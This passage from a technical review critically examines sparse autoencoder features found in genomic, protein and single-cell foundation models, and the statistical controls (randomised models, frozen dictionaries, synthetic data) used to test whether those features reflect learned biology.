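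In *Causal dictionary learning reveals and validates transcription-factor binding features*, Ali (2026) trained TopK SAEs on two genomic language models, Nucleotide Transformer and DNABERT-2, and compared the features with known motifs. Base composition and repeats produced hundreds of false transcription factor features. Ali then used data on where factors actually bind to compare bound sites with DNA of the same composition. A further test checked whether removing a feature changed the model's predictions. For three factors, between 7 and 14 of the 15 features tested per condition passed. Randomly chosen features and scrambled binding labels gave no detectable signal.

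This makes the HyenaDNA result harder to interpret, since Guan and colleagues report no comparison with DNA of matching composition. Two of their best motif features match factors from the C2H2 zinc finger class, many of whose members bind transposable elements. A feature that detects a common repeat could therefore reach high precision.

Borzoi, a supervised regulatory model, is trained on laboratory measurements to predict gene activity and chemical marks on the genome from the DNA sequence. *Learning monosemantic features in multitask DNA regulatory sequence models* applies TopK SAEs to Borzoi's early layers. The features have hundreds of significant matches to transcription factor motifs, motifs for RNA-binding proteins, and transposable elements.

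A motif feature in Borzoi is better evidence that the motif has a regulatory role than one in Evo 2, because representing any recurring sequence can improve Evo 2's predictions, whereas Borzoi's improve only if the sequence helps predict the measurements. But Borzoi's early layers process short stretches of DNA, so motifs are nearly all they could represent. Any representation of how motifs combine to control a gene would have to be in later layers. Nagai and colleagues caution that individual SAE features in genomic models often capture fragments or mixtures of signals, and they recommend testing features by changing the input sequence instead of relying on motif matches.

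### A feature that revealed contaminated data

*Decode-gLM* (2025), from the University of Oxford, reports SAE features in Nucleotide Transformer for more than 100 kinds of annotation. One feature matched the CMV enhancer, a regulatory sequence from a human virus, even though the training data excluded viral genomes.

The team traced the signal to contamination in the reference databases. Laboratories routinely include the CMV enhancer in artificial DNA to switch on genes, so pieces of it can end up in sequences that researchers submit as the genomes of other organisms. This is some of the best evidence that a genomic feature reflects something real, because the label implied an unexpected fact about the training data that the team could check without the model. A feature that only loosely matched viral-looking DNA would not have led them to actual copies of the sequence.

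The same method could help with safety. Brixi and colleagues left viruses that infect eukaryotes out of Evo 2's training data and confirmed the exclusion by showing that Evo 2 predicts such viruses poorly. The model could still predict a few viral sequences well despite a low average score, so searching the SAE for features of human viruses would be a useful second check.

The Oxford team also trained a Meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the feature directions of another SAE. The Meta-SAE splits each feature into more general components. One component was related to several annotations from HIV. HIV-derived DNA is also common in laboratories, so contamination may again be the source.

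### Evolutionary relatedness as a curved surface

A single direction with one activation value works well for a concept such as "exon" or "prophage", but not for relatedness between species, which has no single scale from weak to strong. Goodfire's *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (August 2025) describes relatedness among bacteria as a curved surface in Evo 2's activations. *(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026) explains the method and reports an attempt to repeat it.

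Goodfire represented each of more than 2,400 bacterial species with one vector, the average of layer 24's activations over samples from about 5% of the genome. It connected each species to its 27 nearest neighbours and measured the distance between two species as the shortest path through these connections. This approximates the distance along a curved surface. Goodfire also trained a linear map to a small subspace in which the angles between species would match their distances on the evolutionary tree. The replication used 2,458 species and a ten-dimensional subspace.

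| Distance compared with the evolutionary tree | Correlation | Goodfire | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct distance between activations | Spearman | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Shortest path through neighbours | Pearson | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Distance in the trained subspace | Pearson | 0.98 | 0.50 |

The replication team found the same pattern but much weaker correlations. It had four and a half days, and suspects that its choice of species weakened the correlations, since it took the species from three files of training data instead of sampling the evolutionary tree evenly. The gap is larger than it looks because Goodfire tested its subspace on groups of species left out of training, while the replication scored 0.50 on the same species it had trained on.

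Goodfire's numbers are also weaker evidence for the curve than for the relatedness. Spearman's correlation measures only how well two distances agree on the order of pairs of species, and direct distance already scores 0.80. Pearson's correlation measures how close the relationship is to a straight line. The two coefficients aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that distance along the surface orders the pairs any better than direct distance does.

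If the evolutionary surface is real, an SAE would probably cover it with features that are each active on one patch. For example, if activations lie on a circle, no single direction describes the position on it, but a dozen features could each be active on one arc and together reconstruct every point. On the evolutionary surface, each patch would be a group of related bacteria. A researcher would find a clean feature for each group, label it with a taxonomic name and measure a high F1 score. The labels would not show how closely the groups are related, which is the main thing the surface represents.

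A linear map was enough to recover relatedness in the trained subspace, so the information does lie along directions, but it is spread across several of them. This is a problem for the assumption that each concept has one direction, but not for linear methods in general.

A more basic objection is that Evo 2 may not represent evolution at all. Related species have similar DNA, and any model that gives similar vectors to similar DNA will place relatives close together. Even the curve could arise this way. In the simplest model of DNA evolution, the share of positions at which two sequences differ is

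p = ¾ (1 − e^(−4d/3))

where d is the average number of substitutions per position since the two sequences separated. When d is 0.5, 1 and 2, p is about 0.36, 0.55 and 0.70. The difference levels off because later mutations often hit positions that have already changed. A crude code that only recorded the letter at each position would therefore show a curved relationship with evolutionary distance too.

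Goodfire partly answers this objection by averaging over samples from the genome, which removes any position-by-position comparison. But averaging keeps genome-wide statistics, such as GC content, the frequencies of short DNA sequences, and codon preferences, and related organisms tend to be similar in all of these. GC content alone could not produce a correlation of 0.98, since it is a single number and distant lineages often have the same value, but the frequencies of all 256 four-letter sequences contain far more information.

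Raju (2026), in *The Geometric Alignment Tax*, gives some reason to take the frequencies of short nucleotide words seriously. DNA can be read from either strand, and Raju tested whether Evo 2 preserves the distances between sequences when given the opposite strand. It preserved them well for real DNA and poorly for random DNA. Raju then shuffled each real sequence, destroying its genes and motifs but keeping its counts of neighbouring nucleotide pairs. The shuffled sequences recovered 97% of the difference between real and random DNA, compared with 3% for sequences that matched only the collection's average pair frequencies. Raju concludes that Evo 2's vectors act as a record of each sequence's short-word counts. That is too strong as a general description, given the features for exons and frameshifts, but averaging over many regions would blur those features and keep the word counts.

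The small size of the subspace is weak evidence that Evo 2 organises its activations around relatedness between species and uses it to predict DNA, although knowing the species would certainly help with prediction. Researchers chose the number of dimensions and then trained the map to fit the tree, and word frequencies might fit into ten dimensions just as well.

Researchers could test this directly by training the same map on each genome's word frequencies instead of Evo 2's vectors, then comparing the two maps on groups of species left out of training. If word frequencies reached a similar correlation, the tree would be evidence about genomes and not about Evo 2. Researchers could also build a tree from Evo 2's vectors and compare its branches with the accepted ones. Distantly related lineages with similar composition would be the most informative cases, since word frequencies would wrongly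 group them together.

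## What features have been found in single-cell models

Features in protein and DNA models are active at positions that researchers can compare with a structure or an annotated genome. The genes in a cell have no natural order, so for a single-cell feature, researchers can compare only a list of its most active genes with known gene sets.

A feature's gene list leaves out the context in which the genes matter. In *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) traced how individual genes contributed to cell-type predictions from scGPT and another model, Cell2Sentence. They examined four pairs of closely related blood cell types and the two marker genes that each pair shares. The shared markers contributed almost nothing alone and were informative mainly through interactions with the cell's other genes. An SAE feature could also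 depend on such interactions, which its gene list wouldn't show.

A more serious problem is that co-expression can look like regulation. One feature in Geneformer's first layer is most active on the genes RRM1, E2F1, MCM4, MCM6 and RAD51. E2F1 encodes a transcription factor that switches on genes for copying DNA, including MCM4 and MCM6, and the feature has a significant match in TRRUST, the database of regulatory relationships. But cells raise the activity of all five genes around the time they copy their DNA, so a model that had learned only that these genes are active in the same cells could have the same feature with the same match.

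### The Geneformer and scGPT atlas

Kendiukhov's atlas catalogues 82,525 active features from Geneformer and 24,527 from scGPT. In Geneformer, 52.4% of the features matched at least one known gene set, compared with 31.0% in scGPT. Gene Ontology and Reactome supplied nearly 90% of the Geneformer matches, and TRRUST less than 1%. Kendiukhov suggests that scGPT has fewer matches because the way it encodes gene expression spreads information more evenly across features. The two sets of SAEs were also trained on data from different cells, which could explain the gap just as well.

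The share of Geneformer features with a match is 58.6% in the first layer, falls to 45.4% in layer 8, recovers to 56.2% in layer 11 and ends at 47.0% in the last layer. Kendiukhov calls this profile U-shaped and interprets it as a hierarchy in which early layers represent basic molecular machinery, middle layers perform more abstract computation, later layers represent broader programs such as cell differentiation, and the last layers prepare the prediction.

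A simpler explanation could account for at least the first decline. In the earliest layers, a token's vector mostly encodes which gene it represents, so a feature tends to be active on the same genes in every cell. Gene sets are also fixed lists, so they match such features well. Later layers mix in information about the rest of the cell, so a feature may be active on a gene in some cells but not in others. Kendiukhov averaged each feature's activation over all cells before choosing its top 20 genes, which removes this variation. A lower match rate could mean that features are more abstract or just that gene lists describe them badly. In scGPT, the rate stays between 28.7% and 33.9%, with no clear pattern across layers.

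Kendiukhov also looked for connections between features in different layers. Two features count as connected if they are active on the same gene in the same cell at least eight times as often as expected by chance. In the three pairs of Geneformer layers compared, between 97% and 99.8% of features had at least one connection. One of the strongest linked an early feature for mTORC1, a protein complex that controls growth, to a later feature for autophagy, in which a cell recycles its own parts. Because mTORC1 suppresses autophagy in real cells, databases list many of the same genes under both processes. Features that respond to the same genes will be active together whatever their labels, so this connection may reflect the shared genes rather than the suppression.

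### Whether the features show superposition

Kendiukhov's figure of at least 82,525 concepts in 1,152 dimensions, or more than 70 per dimension, is the total across the dictionaries of all 18 layers. Each layer averages only about 4 features per dimension (82,525 / (18 × 1,152)), which is the expansion factor. An expansion factor of eight might well have doubled the number of "concepts".

Claye and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes, and the number of active features closely followed the dictionary size. For scGPT's 512-dimensional cell vectors, a dictionary of 1,000 features had 964 active ones, and a dictionary of 10,000 had 8,799. For scVI, whose vectors have only 50 dimensions, a dictionary of 10,000 had 8,790 active features. By Kendiukhov's reasoning, scVI would represent at least 8,790 concepts in 50 dimensions.

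Adding up the features from all layers would be more reasonable if each layer represented different concepts. Kendiukhov finds that only 2 to 3% of features have a close match in the next layer. But SAEs trained on the same layer from different starting points often learn different features too. Without a second SAE on the same layer as a control, the low match rate could come from changes in Geneformer's representations or from differences between SAE training runs.

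The other argument for superposition is a comparison with singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the perpendicular axes along which the activations vary most. Only 189 of the 82,525 features had a direction with a cosine above 0.7 to any of the top 50 axes in their layer. Kendiukhov describes the other 99.8% as "invisible to SVD" and regards them as confirmation of massive superposition.

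Random directions would produce nearly the same result. In 1,152 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and a given axis is typically about 1/√1,152 ≈ 0.03. The matching threshold of 0.7 is more than 20 times as large, so practically 100% of the directions in a random dictionary would count as invisible to SVD.

Even a dictionary built to match the axes could not do much better. If several directions are perpendicular to one another, the squares of their cosines with any one axis add up to at most 1. Two directions with a cosine of 0.7 already use up

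2 × 0.7² = 0.98

so each axis can match no more than two of them, and 50 axes can match 100. That is about 2% of the 4,608 features in a layer. The SAE's directions are not exactly perpendicular, but their average cosine, ignoring sign, is only 0.03 to 0.04, so the real limit is probably similar. The great majority of features had to fail this test, whatever Geneformer had learned.

Calling the features that fail the test "invisible" is also misleading, because the 1,152 SVD axes together can describe any direction. For example, an equal mix of three axes has a cosine of 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 with each of them, so it fails even though those three axes describe it completely. Kendiukhov reports that the SAEs explain 77 to 85% of the variance and the top 50 axes only 31 to 38%, but the SAEs could use a different 32 features for each token, while the 50 axes were the same for all tokens. A fairer comparison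 would use the best 32 of the 1,152 axes for each token.

Only 27 of the 189 features that matched SVD directions, or 14.3%, had a gene-set label, compared with 52.5% of the rest. The directions of greatest variance therefore seem less related to known biological processes, and may reflect something general, such as a gene's rank in the cell. A researcher who examined only these directions could miss much of the biology in Geneformer, which is a good reason to use an SAE even without superposition.

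### The perturbation test

The most important experiment in the atlas concerns regulation. CRISPR interference (CRISPRi) suppresses a chosen gene by blocking its transcription. If the gene encodes a transcription factor, the genes it regulates should change too. Kendiukhov used a genome-wide CRISPRi screen in K562 cells to test whether Geneformer's features follow these changes:

1. Kendiukhov chose 100 suppressed genes, with 20 cells for each. Of these genes, 48 encode transcription factors with known targets in TRRUST.
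2. The cells went through Geneformer and the SAE for layer 11. A feature counted as responding if its activations differed significantly from those at 100,000 gene positions in unperturbed cells and the effect was larger than 0.5.
3. For each transcription factor, Fisher's exact test showed whether the top genes of the responding features included more of the factor's known targets than chance would give.

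Suppressing a gene changed at least one feature in 92 of the 100 cases, and 2.5 features on average. But only three of the 48 transcription factors (6.2%) passed the third step: MAX, PHB2 and SRF. Kendiukhov had set a target of 30%.

Kendiukhov then repeated the test with the SAEs trained on K562 cells and three tissues. At layer 11, five factors passed (ATF5, BRCA1, GATA1, NFRKB and RBMX), none of which was among the original three.

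If the features contained no information about regulation and each of the 48 factors had a 5% chance of passing by luck, we would expect 48 × 0.05 = 2.4 passes. The last column of the table gives the probability of doing at least as well as the SAE by luck.

| Cells used to train the SAE | Layer | Factors that passed, of 48 | Probability by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| K562 | 11 | 3 | 0.43 |
| K562 and three tissues | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
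| K562 and three tissues | 5 | 4 | 0.22 |
| K562 and three tissues | 11 | 5 | 0.09 |
| K562 and three tissues | 17 | 1 | 0.91 |

Features with no regulatory information could easily produce three passes by chance. Five are less likely, but that was the result from the best of four layers. Across all four layers, the mixed SAEs passed 10 of 192 tests, and chance alone would give 9.6. Kendiukhov describes the change from three to five as a marginal improvement, but it's not clear that there was any regulatory signal to improve.

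The 5% rate is an assumption, because Kendiukhov doesn't give the threshold for this test. Testing each responding feature separately would raise the rate of chance passes, while correcting for multiple tests or using very short target lists would lower it. If the true rate were 1%, three passes would be a weak but real signal. Kendiukhov could measure the rate by testing each factor against another factor's target list and counting how many still pass.

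### Model, dictionary or screen

Kendiukhov attributes the failure to Geneformer because a dictionary trained on more varied cells hardly helped. That result rules out only one possible fault in the dictionary, too little variety in its training cells. Both sets of SAEs had the same size and the same number of active features, and at layer 11 the K562 version left 18% of the variance unexplained. The effects of suppressing one gene may be small enough to fall within that unexplained variance.

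Kendiukhov also notes that 64.5% of the K562 features had a known transcription factor among their top genes, compared with 60.5% with mixed training, and concludes that a lack of such features was not the problem. But a list of 20 genes will often contain a transcription factor by chance. If 5% of genes encode one, the probability is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

A more basic problem is that the test doesn't require Geneformer to predict what happens when a factor is suppressed, because the model is given the expression profile of the perturbed cell. If the factor's targets have become less active, their ranks in the input have already changed, so a feature for those genes could respond even if Geneformer had learned nothing about what regulates them. Neither passing nor failing the test would therefore show whether Geneformer has learned regulatory relationships.

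The test may instead have failed because the changes were hard to detect. Twenty cells is a small sample, since single-cell data contain so many zeros. Kendiukhov's comparison also covers all of a cell's genes, about 2,000 on average, while a typical feature is active at only 0.7% of positions (32 of every 4,608). A feature that changed at only a few target genes might therefore not count as responding. Some of the targets in TRRUST also come from other cell types and may not respond to the transcription factor in K562 cells.

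Kendiukhov could distinguish these explanations with a control that uses no model, by taking the genes whose measured expression changed in the same 20 cells and testing them against the same target lists. If only about three factors passed, the problem would be in the screen or the database. If 30 passed, Geneformer or the SAE must have lost the information, and a probe on the raw activations could show which.

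Some evidence suggests that the choice of database matters. *Causal circuit tracing reveals distinct computational architectures in single-cell foundation models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) derived pairs of genes from the effects that features have on one another. The pairs matched TRRUST only 1.12 times as often as expected by chance, but they matched ENCODE, a collection of experiments that record where transcription factors bind to DNA, 2.06 times as often. Kendiukhov interprets this as a sign that the models contain a weak regulatory signal.

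The choice of background could also produce this enrichment. The comparison includes 22,076 genes as possible targets, many of which are probably inactive in K562 cells. Transcription factors bind mostly near active genes, and Geneformer's features can involve only genes active in the cell. Pairs of active genes would therefore match the binding data more often than random pairs even if the model had learned nothing about regulation. Comparing Geneformer's pairs with other pairs that have similar expression levels would remove this advantage.

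Kendiukhov also checked whether the pairs predict if a gene's expression rises or falls in the K562 screen. For the 3,545 pairs with binding evidence, the predictions were 0.89 percentage points better than chance, compared with 0.03 points for the other 781,542 pairs. Kendiukhov emphasises the 30-fold ratio, but the standard error for 3,545 pairs is about 0.8 points even if the pairs are independent, so the difference could easily be noise.

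Kendiukhov recommends including perturbation data in pretraining, but results from models that already use such data in a later stage are not encouraging. In *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied predictors that combine a frozen single-cell model, such as scGPT, with a decoder trained on CRISPRi screens. The correlation between predicted and measured changes averaged 0.34 to 0.44, depending on the single-cell model, while a linear regression on the decoder's inputs reached 0.37 to 0.40. For perturbations whose effects were unlike any in the training data, the full predictors' correlation dropped to between 0.07 and 0.14.

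The predictors did well on RPL6, a ribosomal gene, because the training data included other ribosomal genes with similar effects. They did badly on SNAPC5, for which the training data had no similar gene. Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to the decoder, so the single-cell models may still contain regulatory information. Their results also show that a model can train on thousands of perturbations and still rely mostly on similarity to training examples.

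### Attention and co-expression

Attention weights may also contain information about gene regulation. They determine how much each gene's vector draws on the vectors of other genes, and the Geneformer and scGPT papers both present them as a way to infer gene networks. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested whether Geneformer's attention identifies the genes whose expression changes when another gene is suppressed.

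The table below compares attention with two much simpler scores in K562 cells and in RPE1, a retinal cell line. Each number is the probability that a gene that changed has a higher score than one that didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Score | K562 | RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
| Geneformer's attention between the two genes | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation between the two genes' expression | 0.703 | 0.658 |
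| Variance of the second gene's expression | 0.881 | 0.866 |

A gene's variance is the same whichever gene the experiment suppresses, so its high score means that some genes change after almost any perturbation. Kendiukhov then combined three such single-gene properties and got a score of 0.895 in K562 cells. Adding attention lowered the score by 0.0004, although the data included nearly 560,000 pairs of genes.

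This is strong evidence that attention does not help predict these changes. The evidence is weaker for the title's claim that attention captures co-expression. Attention and correlation score equally in K562, but they could do so by ranking different genes highly. Attention is clearly better than correlation in RPE1, but it was clearly worse (0.55 against 0.65) in a K562 experiment that activated genes instead of suppressing them.

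Another of Kendiukhov's analyses suggests that attention depends heavily on the properties of single genes. Attention and correlation both recover some of the regulatory pairs in TRRUST. When the analysis corrected for each gene's expression statistics, attention lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing, while correlation lost only about a tenth. High attention between two genes may therefore often mean only that one of them is highly expressed or very variable.

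Kendiukhov's two studies also found the strongest signs of gene regulation in different layers of Geneformer. Attention recovers TRRUST pairs best in the late layers, while in the atlas, matches between features and a transcription factor's targets are most common in the first four layers. If both measures followed a single representation of regulation, they would probably peak in similar layers.

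The perspective *From Observation to Insight* (2026) calls the single-cell results "a more cautionary tale", in contrast to the more promising work on protein models. It argues that interpretability explains the model and not the world. This distinction matters especially for single-cell models, because if a model has learned co-expression, an accurate description of the model still describes co-expression.

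### Technical signals

Gene expression counts also depend on how a laboratory collected the data. Laboratories differ in how they separate cells, how many RNA molecules they capture and how long they wait before processing a sample. A model can therefore predict the counts of hidden genes better if it encodes which laboratory produced the data.

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* reports features for biological and technical signals in scGPT, Geneformer and scFoundation. The models encode these signals differently. An October 2025 preprint of the study, which covered only scGPT and scFoundation, also reports that many features capture a cell type in several datasets but often don't combine into one general representation of it. For example, a model might have one feature for T cells from some studies and another for T cells from the rest.

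Kendiukhov's labels can't identify technical features, because all five databases describe biology. A feature for cells stressed by handling would probably match a stress gene set and be given a biological name. Kendiukhov also tested features for enrichment in 56 cell types and found that 99% of scGPT's features at layer 7 were enriched in at least one. But almost any gene is more active in some cell types than in others, so a feature that tracked a single gene's activity could pass this test without representing a cell type.

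Some of the features that Claye and colleagues describe may partly reflect technical artefacts. They trained their SAEs on collections of immune cells, using one vector per cell instead of one per gene. Their immunologist labelled one scVI feature "activated antigen-presenting cells", and most of its ten main genes fit that label. The others include HBA2, which encodes part of haemoglobin, and ALB, which encodes a blood protein made in the liver. Immune cells make little of either protein. RNA from burst cells often leaks into the rest of a sample, which may explain why these two genes appear in the feature. Leaked RNA could also explain an scGPT feature for the hardened outer layers of skin and similar tissues, which was also found in immune cells, or a few cells in the collection might be mislabelled.

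Claye and colleagues also checked how much information their features preserve. A simple classifier distinguished seven immune cell types with an accuracy of 0.86 from scGPT's features and 0.87 from its neurons. For the three phases of the cell cycle, the accuracies were 0.49 and 0.48, not far above the 0.33 expected from guessing. The neurons did no better than the features, so the SAE is not the main problem. scGPT had little information about the phase, because its input contained only eight of the 97 genes that defined the phases.

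The method for choosing a feature's gene list also matters. In *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, Schuster (2025) applied SAEs to several single-cell models, including Geneformer, and introduced scFeatureLens, a tool that automatically links features to gene sets. An early version used the genes whose expression differed most between cells with and without the feature. Claye and colleagues instead ranked genes by how much the feature changed when they replaced each gene's value. When they then replaced the values of the genes on each list in order, their list reduced the feature's activation faster. This result was nearly guaranteed because they had ranked the genes by almost the same effect, but it confirms that many genes whose expression differs between the cells have little influence on the feature.

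### Features compared with raw dimensions

The atlas has no baseline for its percentages of labelled features, but a smaller study of a different model includes one. *Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model* describes TopK SAEs trained on layer 12 of AIDO.Cell with PBMC3K, a small standard dataset of blood cells. About 64% of the features matched a Gene Ontology set, compared with about 34% of the raw activations.

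The SAE features clearly do better, by roughly the same factor as in Simon and Zou's small protein model. But a list of genes can easily match something in a database. Even the raw activations score slightly higher than the 31% that Kendiukhov found for scGPT's features, although Kendiukhov tested against five databases instead of one. The two studies used different cells and models, so scGPT's neurons might score much lower than AIDO.Cell's. If they also score 31%, the SAE has made scGPT no easier to label. Kendiukhov could check this by running the same enrichment tests on the 512 neurons in each layer of scGPT.

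## Whether the features reflect what the model learned: random models and other controls

A feature can match a biological label even if the model has learned nothing about that biology. The pattern may already be present in the input, or the dictionary may be so large that some feature would match by chance. A match can also happen to appear in one training run but not in others. The table below lists a control for each of these explanations.

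| Control | What the researcher does | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised model | Randomises the model's weights, then trains an SAE on it as usual | The input and the network's architecture produce the score without any learning |
| Partly frozen SAE | Keeps the trained model but fixes part of the SAE at random values | Almost any large dictionary would reach the same score |
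| New seed | Retrains the SAE from different random starting values | The feature is an accident of one training run |

An SAE can pass one of these controls and fail another. Suppose zinc fingers stand out so strongly in a trained model's activations that even random directions detect them. The zinc-finger features would then disappear in a randomised model, but a partly frozen SAE would still have them.

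### Randomised models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the first control to Pythia open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on each trained model and on three randomised versions of it. The first was the model before training. The second replaced the values in each weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. The third did the same but kept each token's trained input and output vectors. As a negative control, they also ran the trained model with fresh random noise in place of every token's vector, so that a token had no consistent representation.

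A language model then described each of 100 features from each SAE and used the descriptions to judge whether marked tokens in new passages activated the feature. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained ones, but the gap narrowed as the models grew.

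The features were different, though. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models the spread increased from layer to layer, but in the randomised ones most features stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. Such a feature gets a high score because a description like "the word *cancer*" is easy to write and predicts its activation very well. Heap and colleagues suggest that text is sparse, because any given concept is rare in it, and that a random network preserves or increases this sparsity.

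They also mention an exception from earlier work, in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. They attribute this to differences between chess and language, since a useful chess concept need not be rare. The scoring may also matter, because chess researchers can compare features with the state of the board, which no single move reveals.

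The difference between trained and randomised models was similarly clear for ESM-2. Simon and Zou shuffled the values within each weight matrix and bias of the 8-million-parameter model, ran the same proteins through it, and trained and scored new SAEs. None of the randomised model's features matched a Swiss-Prot concept, whereas the trained model had thousands of matches. Hundreds of the randomised model's features still matched individual amino acids.

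The two studies agree that a randomised network contains mostly the identity of each token. They differ in how much credit they give a feature for responding to one token. In text, a single word can be an interesting concept, but a single amino acid is almost never enough to identify a biological concept. Even a feature that responded to every cysteine and nothing else would count as matching disulfide bonds only if more than a third of cysteines formed them.

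The shuffled ESM-2 also eases the earlier worry that the scoring makes matches too easy. Simon and Zou scored it the same way as the trained model and found no matches, so the scoring can't produce thousands of matches by itself. They tried only six combinations of SAE settings per layer for the shuffled model, compared with 20 for the trained one, but this could hardly explain such a large difference.

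This control is still weak, because shuffling the weights destroys everything ESM-2 learned. It can't show whether the features depend on chemical rules, memorised protein families or short-range patterns in the sequence. A stronger control would be a model of the same size trained on artificial proteins that keep the short-range patterns of real ones but have no families. Repeating the shuffle on the largest versions of ESM-2 would also be useful, since Heap and colleagues found the clearest separation in small models.

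A randomised single-cell model could be much harder to beat. Geneformer's tokens are genes, so even features that depend only on a token's identity or its rank in the cell could match gene sets. It's hard to interpret the 52.4% of features that Kendiukhov matched in the trained model without knowing whether the figure for a randomised model is, say, 5% or 40%.

### Partly frozen dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether an SAE needs to learn its features at all. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B and constrained them in one of three ways:

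- With a frozen decoder, the feature directions stay at random values, and the SAE learns only when to use them.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction may move, but its cosine with its random starting direction must stay at or above 0.8.
- With a frozen encoder, random weights determine which inputs excite each feature, and the SAE learns only the activation threshold and the decoder.

The table below gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active features on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the most relevant feature for a concept, such as positive reviews. Guessing would score 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as which country a city is in, without altering others, such as its language.

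| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues report that frozen SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on editing, compared with 0.90, 0.72 and 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. The frozen scores come from the best variant for each measure, and no single frozen SAE reached all three. Across both language models, the fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Training improves the SAE, but by much less than one would expect if a high score required learned features.

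The soft-frozen decoder, which did best on interpretability and editing, is also less random than it sounds. If r is a feature's random starting direction, training can move the feature to

d = 0.8 r + 0.6 u

where u is any direction of length one perpendicular to r. A concept's true direction will be almost perpendicular to r, so training can choose u to point along it, which gives d a cosine of about 0.6 with the concept. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction would typically manage about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen feature has practically no chance of coming within 0.8 of an arbitrary concept. That is correct, but an overlap of 0.6 may be enough to be useful, and the encoder is free to learn exactly when the concept occurs. When they raised the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which reduces the possible overlap to about 0.3, probing fell only slightly, from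 0.66 to 0.64, and editing from 0.73 to 0.68.

The frozen encoder is a stricter test because training cannot change what each feature responds to. About 30% of its features still had interpretability scores above 0.7. Its probing score of 0.64 probably comes largely from selection, since the test uses whichever of the SAE's 73,728 features best separates the examples.

Simon and Zou's search for the best of 10,240 features per concept has the same weakness, and their randomised control can't address it. They shuffled ESM-2's weights but fully trained an SAE on both the original and the shuffled model, so the comparison tests what ESM-2 learned and not the choice of dictionary. No published study seems to apply a partly frozen SAE to a protein, genomic or single-cell model.

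This would be easy to test on ESM-2 by freezing the encoder at random values, training the rest of the SAE on the original activations, and counting the Swiss-Prot concepts it matches. If it matched nearly as many as the fully trained SAE, which matched 143, ESM-2 would still have learned the concepts, but almost any large set of directions would reveal them. If it matched only about 15, as the individual neurons did, most of the trained SAE's matches would be due to its learned dictionary.

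### Data with known answers

With artificial data, researchers can check directly whether an SAE finds the right directions. In a simulation by Korznikov and colleagues, TopK recovered 43% of the true directions and the other three SAEs recovered at most 9%, although all four explained most of the variance.

An SAE can miss most of the dictionary and lose very little reconstruction accuracy because some directions are active far more often than others. The probability that a direction is active ranges from about 3 in a million to 6 in 100, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The most frequent 9% of directions therefore account for about 59% of all activity, and the most frequent 43% account for nearly 99%.

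Accurate reconstruction of a protein model's activations is weak evidence that an SAE has features for rare concepts. Simon and Zou replaced ESM-2's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and preserved at least 98.4% of the predictive performance that replacing the activations with zeros would remove. An SAE could probably do this without features for most of the rarer protein families.

Rarity explained only part of the failure in the simulation. When Korznikov and colleagues made all 3,200 directions equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but the other three SAEs still recovered almost none, with BatchTopK finding just three directions. TopK may benefit from its strict limit on active features, which leaves fewer ways to reconstruct the data. But it had no such advantage on Gemma, where partly frozen TopK SAEs again came close to fully trained ones.

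Schuster simulated data closer to real gene expression. The simulation starts with hidden variables that represent a cell's core programs, alters them with batch effects and then with factors specific to each cell type, and generates gene counts from the result. Schuster trained ordinary autoencoders on the counts and SAEs on the autoencoders' internal vectors.

The SAE features almost perfectly recovered the counts and the hidden variables immediately behind them, but no individual feature represented the original programs. Standard methods such as principal component analysis identified the variables about as well. Schuster still thinks SAEs have an advantage for finding unknown features and for steering.

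The SAE was only part of the reason the original programs were missed. A linear regression on the autoencoder's whole vector also recovered these programs worst, so much of the information was already lost or no longer in linear form. Batch effects were easier to recover than the original programs.

Real single-cell models may have the same difficulty. The counts reflect a transcription factor's activity only indirectly, whereas co-expressed genes are directly visible in them. This could help explain why Kendiukhov's perturbation test found so few transcription factors, although Schuster's autoencoders are much simpler than Geneformer.

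Schuster also compared the genes associated with each feature with the simulation's table of which hidden variables affect which genes. On average, 75 to 95% of the entries agreed, depending on the cutoff. But if most entries in the table are zero, much of this agreement would occur by chance.

TopK did best in Korznikov and colleagues' simulation, but in Schuster's it had the worst balance between recovering variables and duplicating them, and a plain SAE with an L1 penalty had the best. Korznikov and colleagues set k to 20, the true average number of active directions. Nobody knows the equivalent number for a protein or a cell, so TopK may not do as well on them.

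### Different seeds

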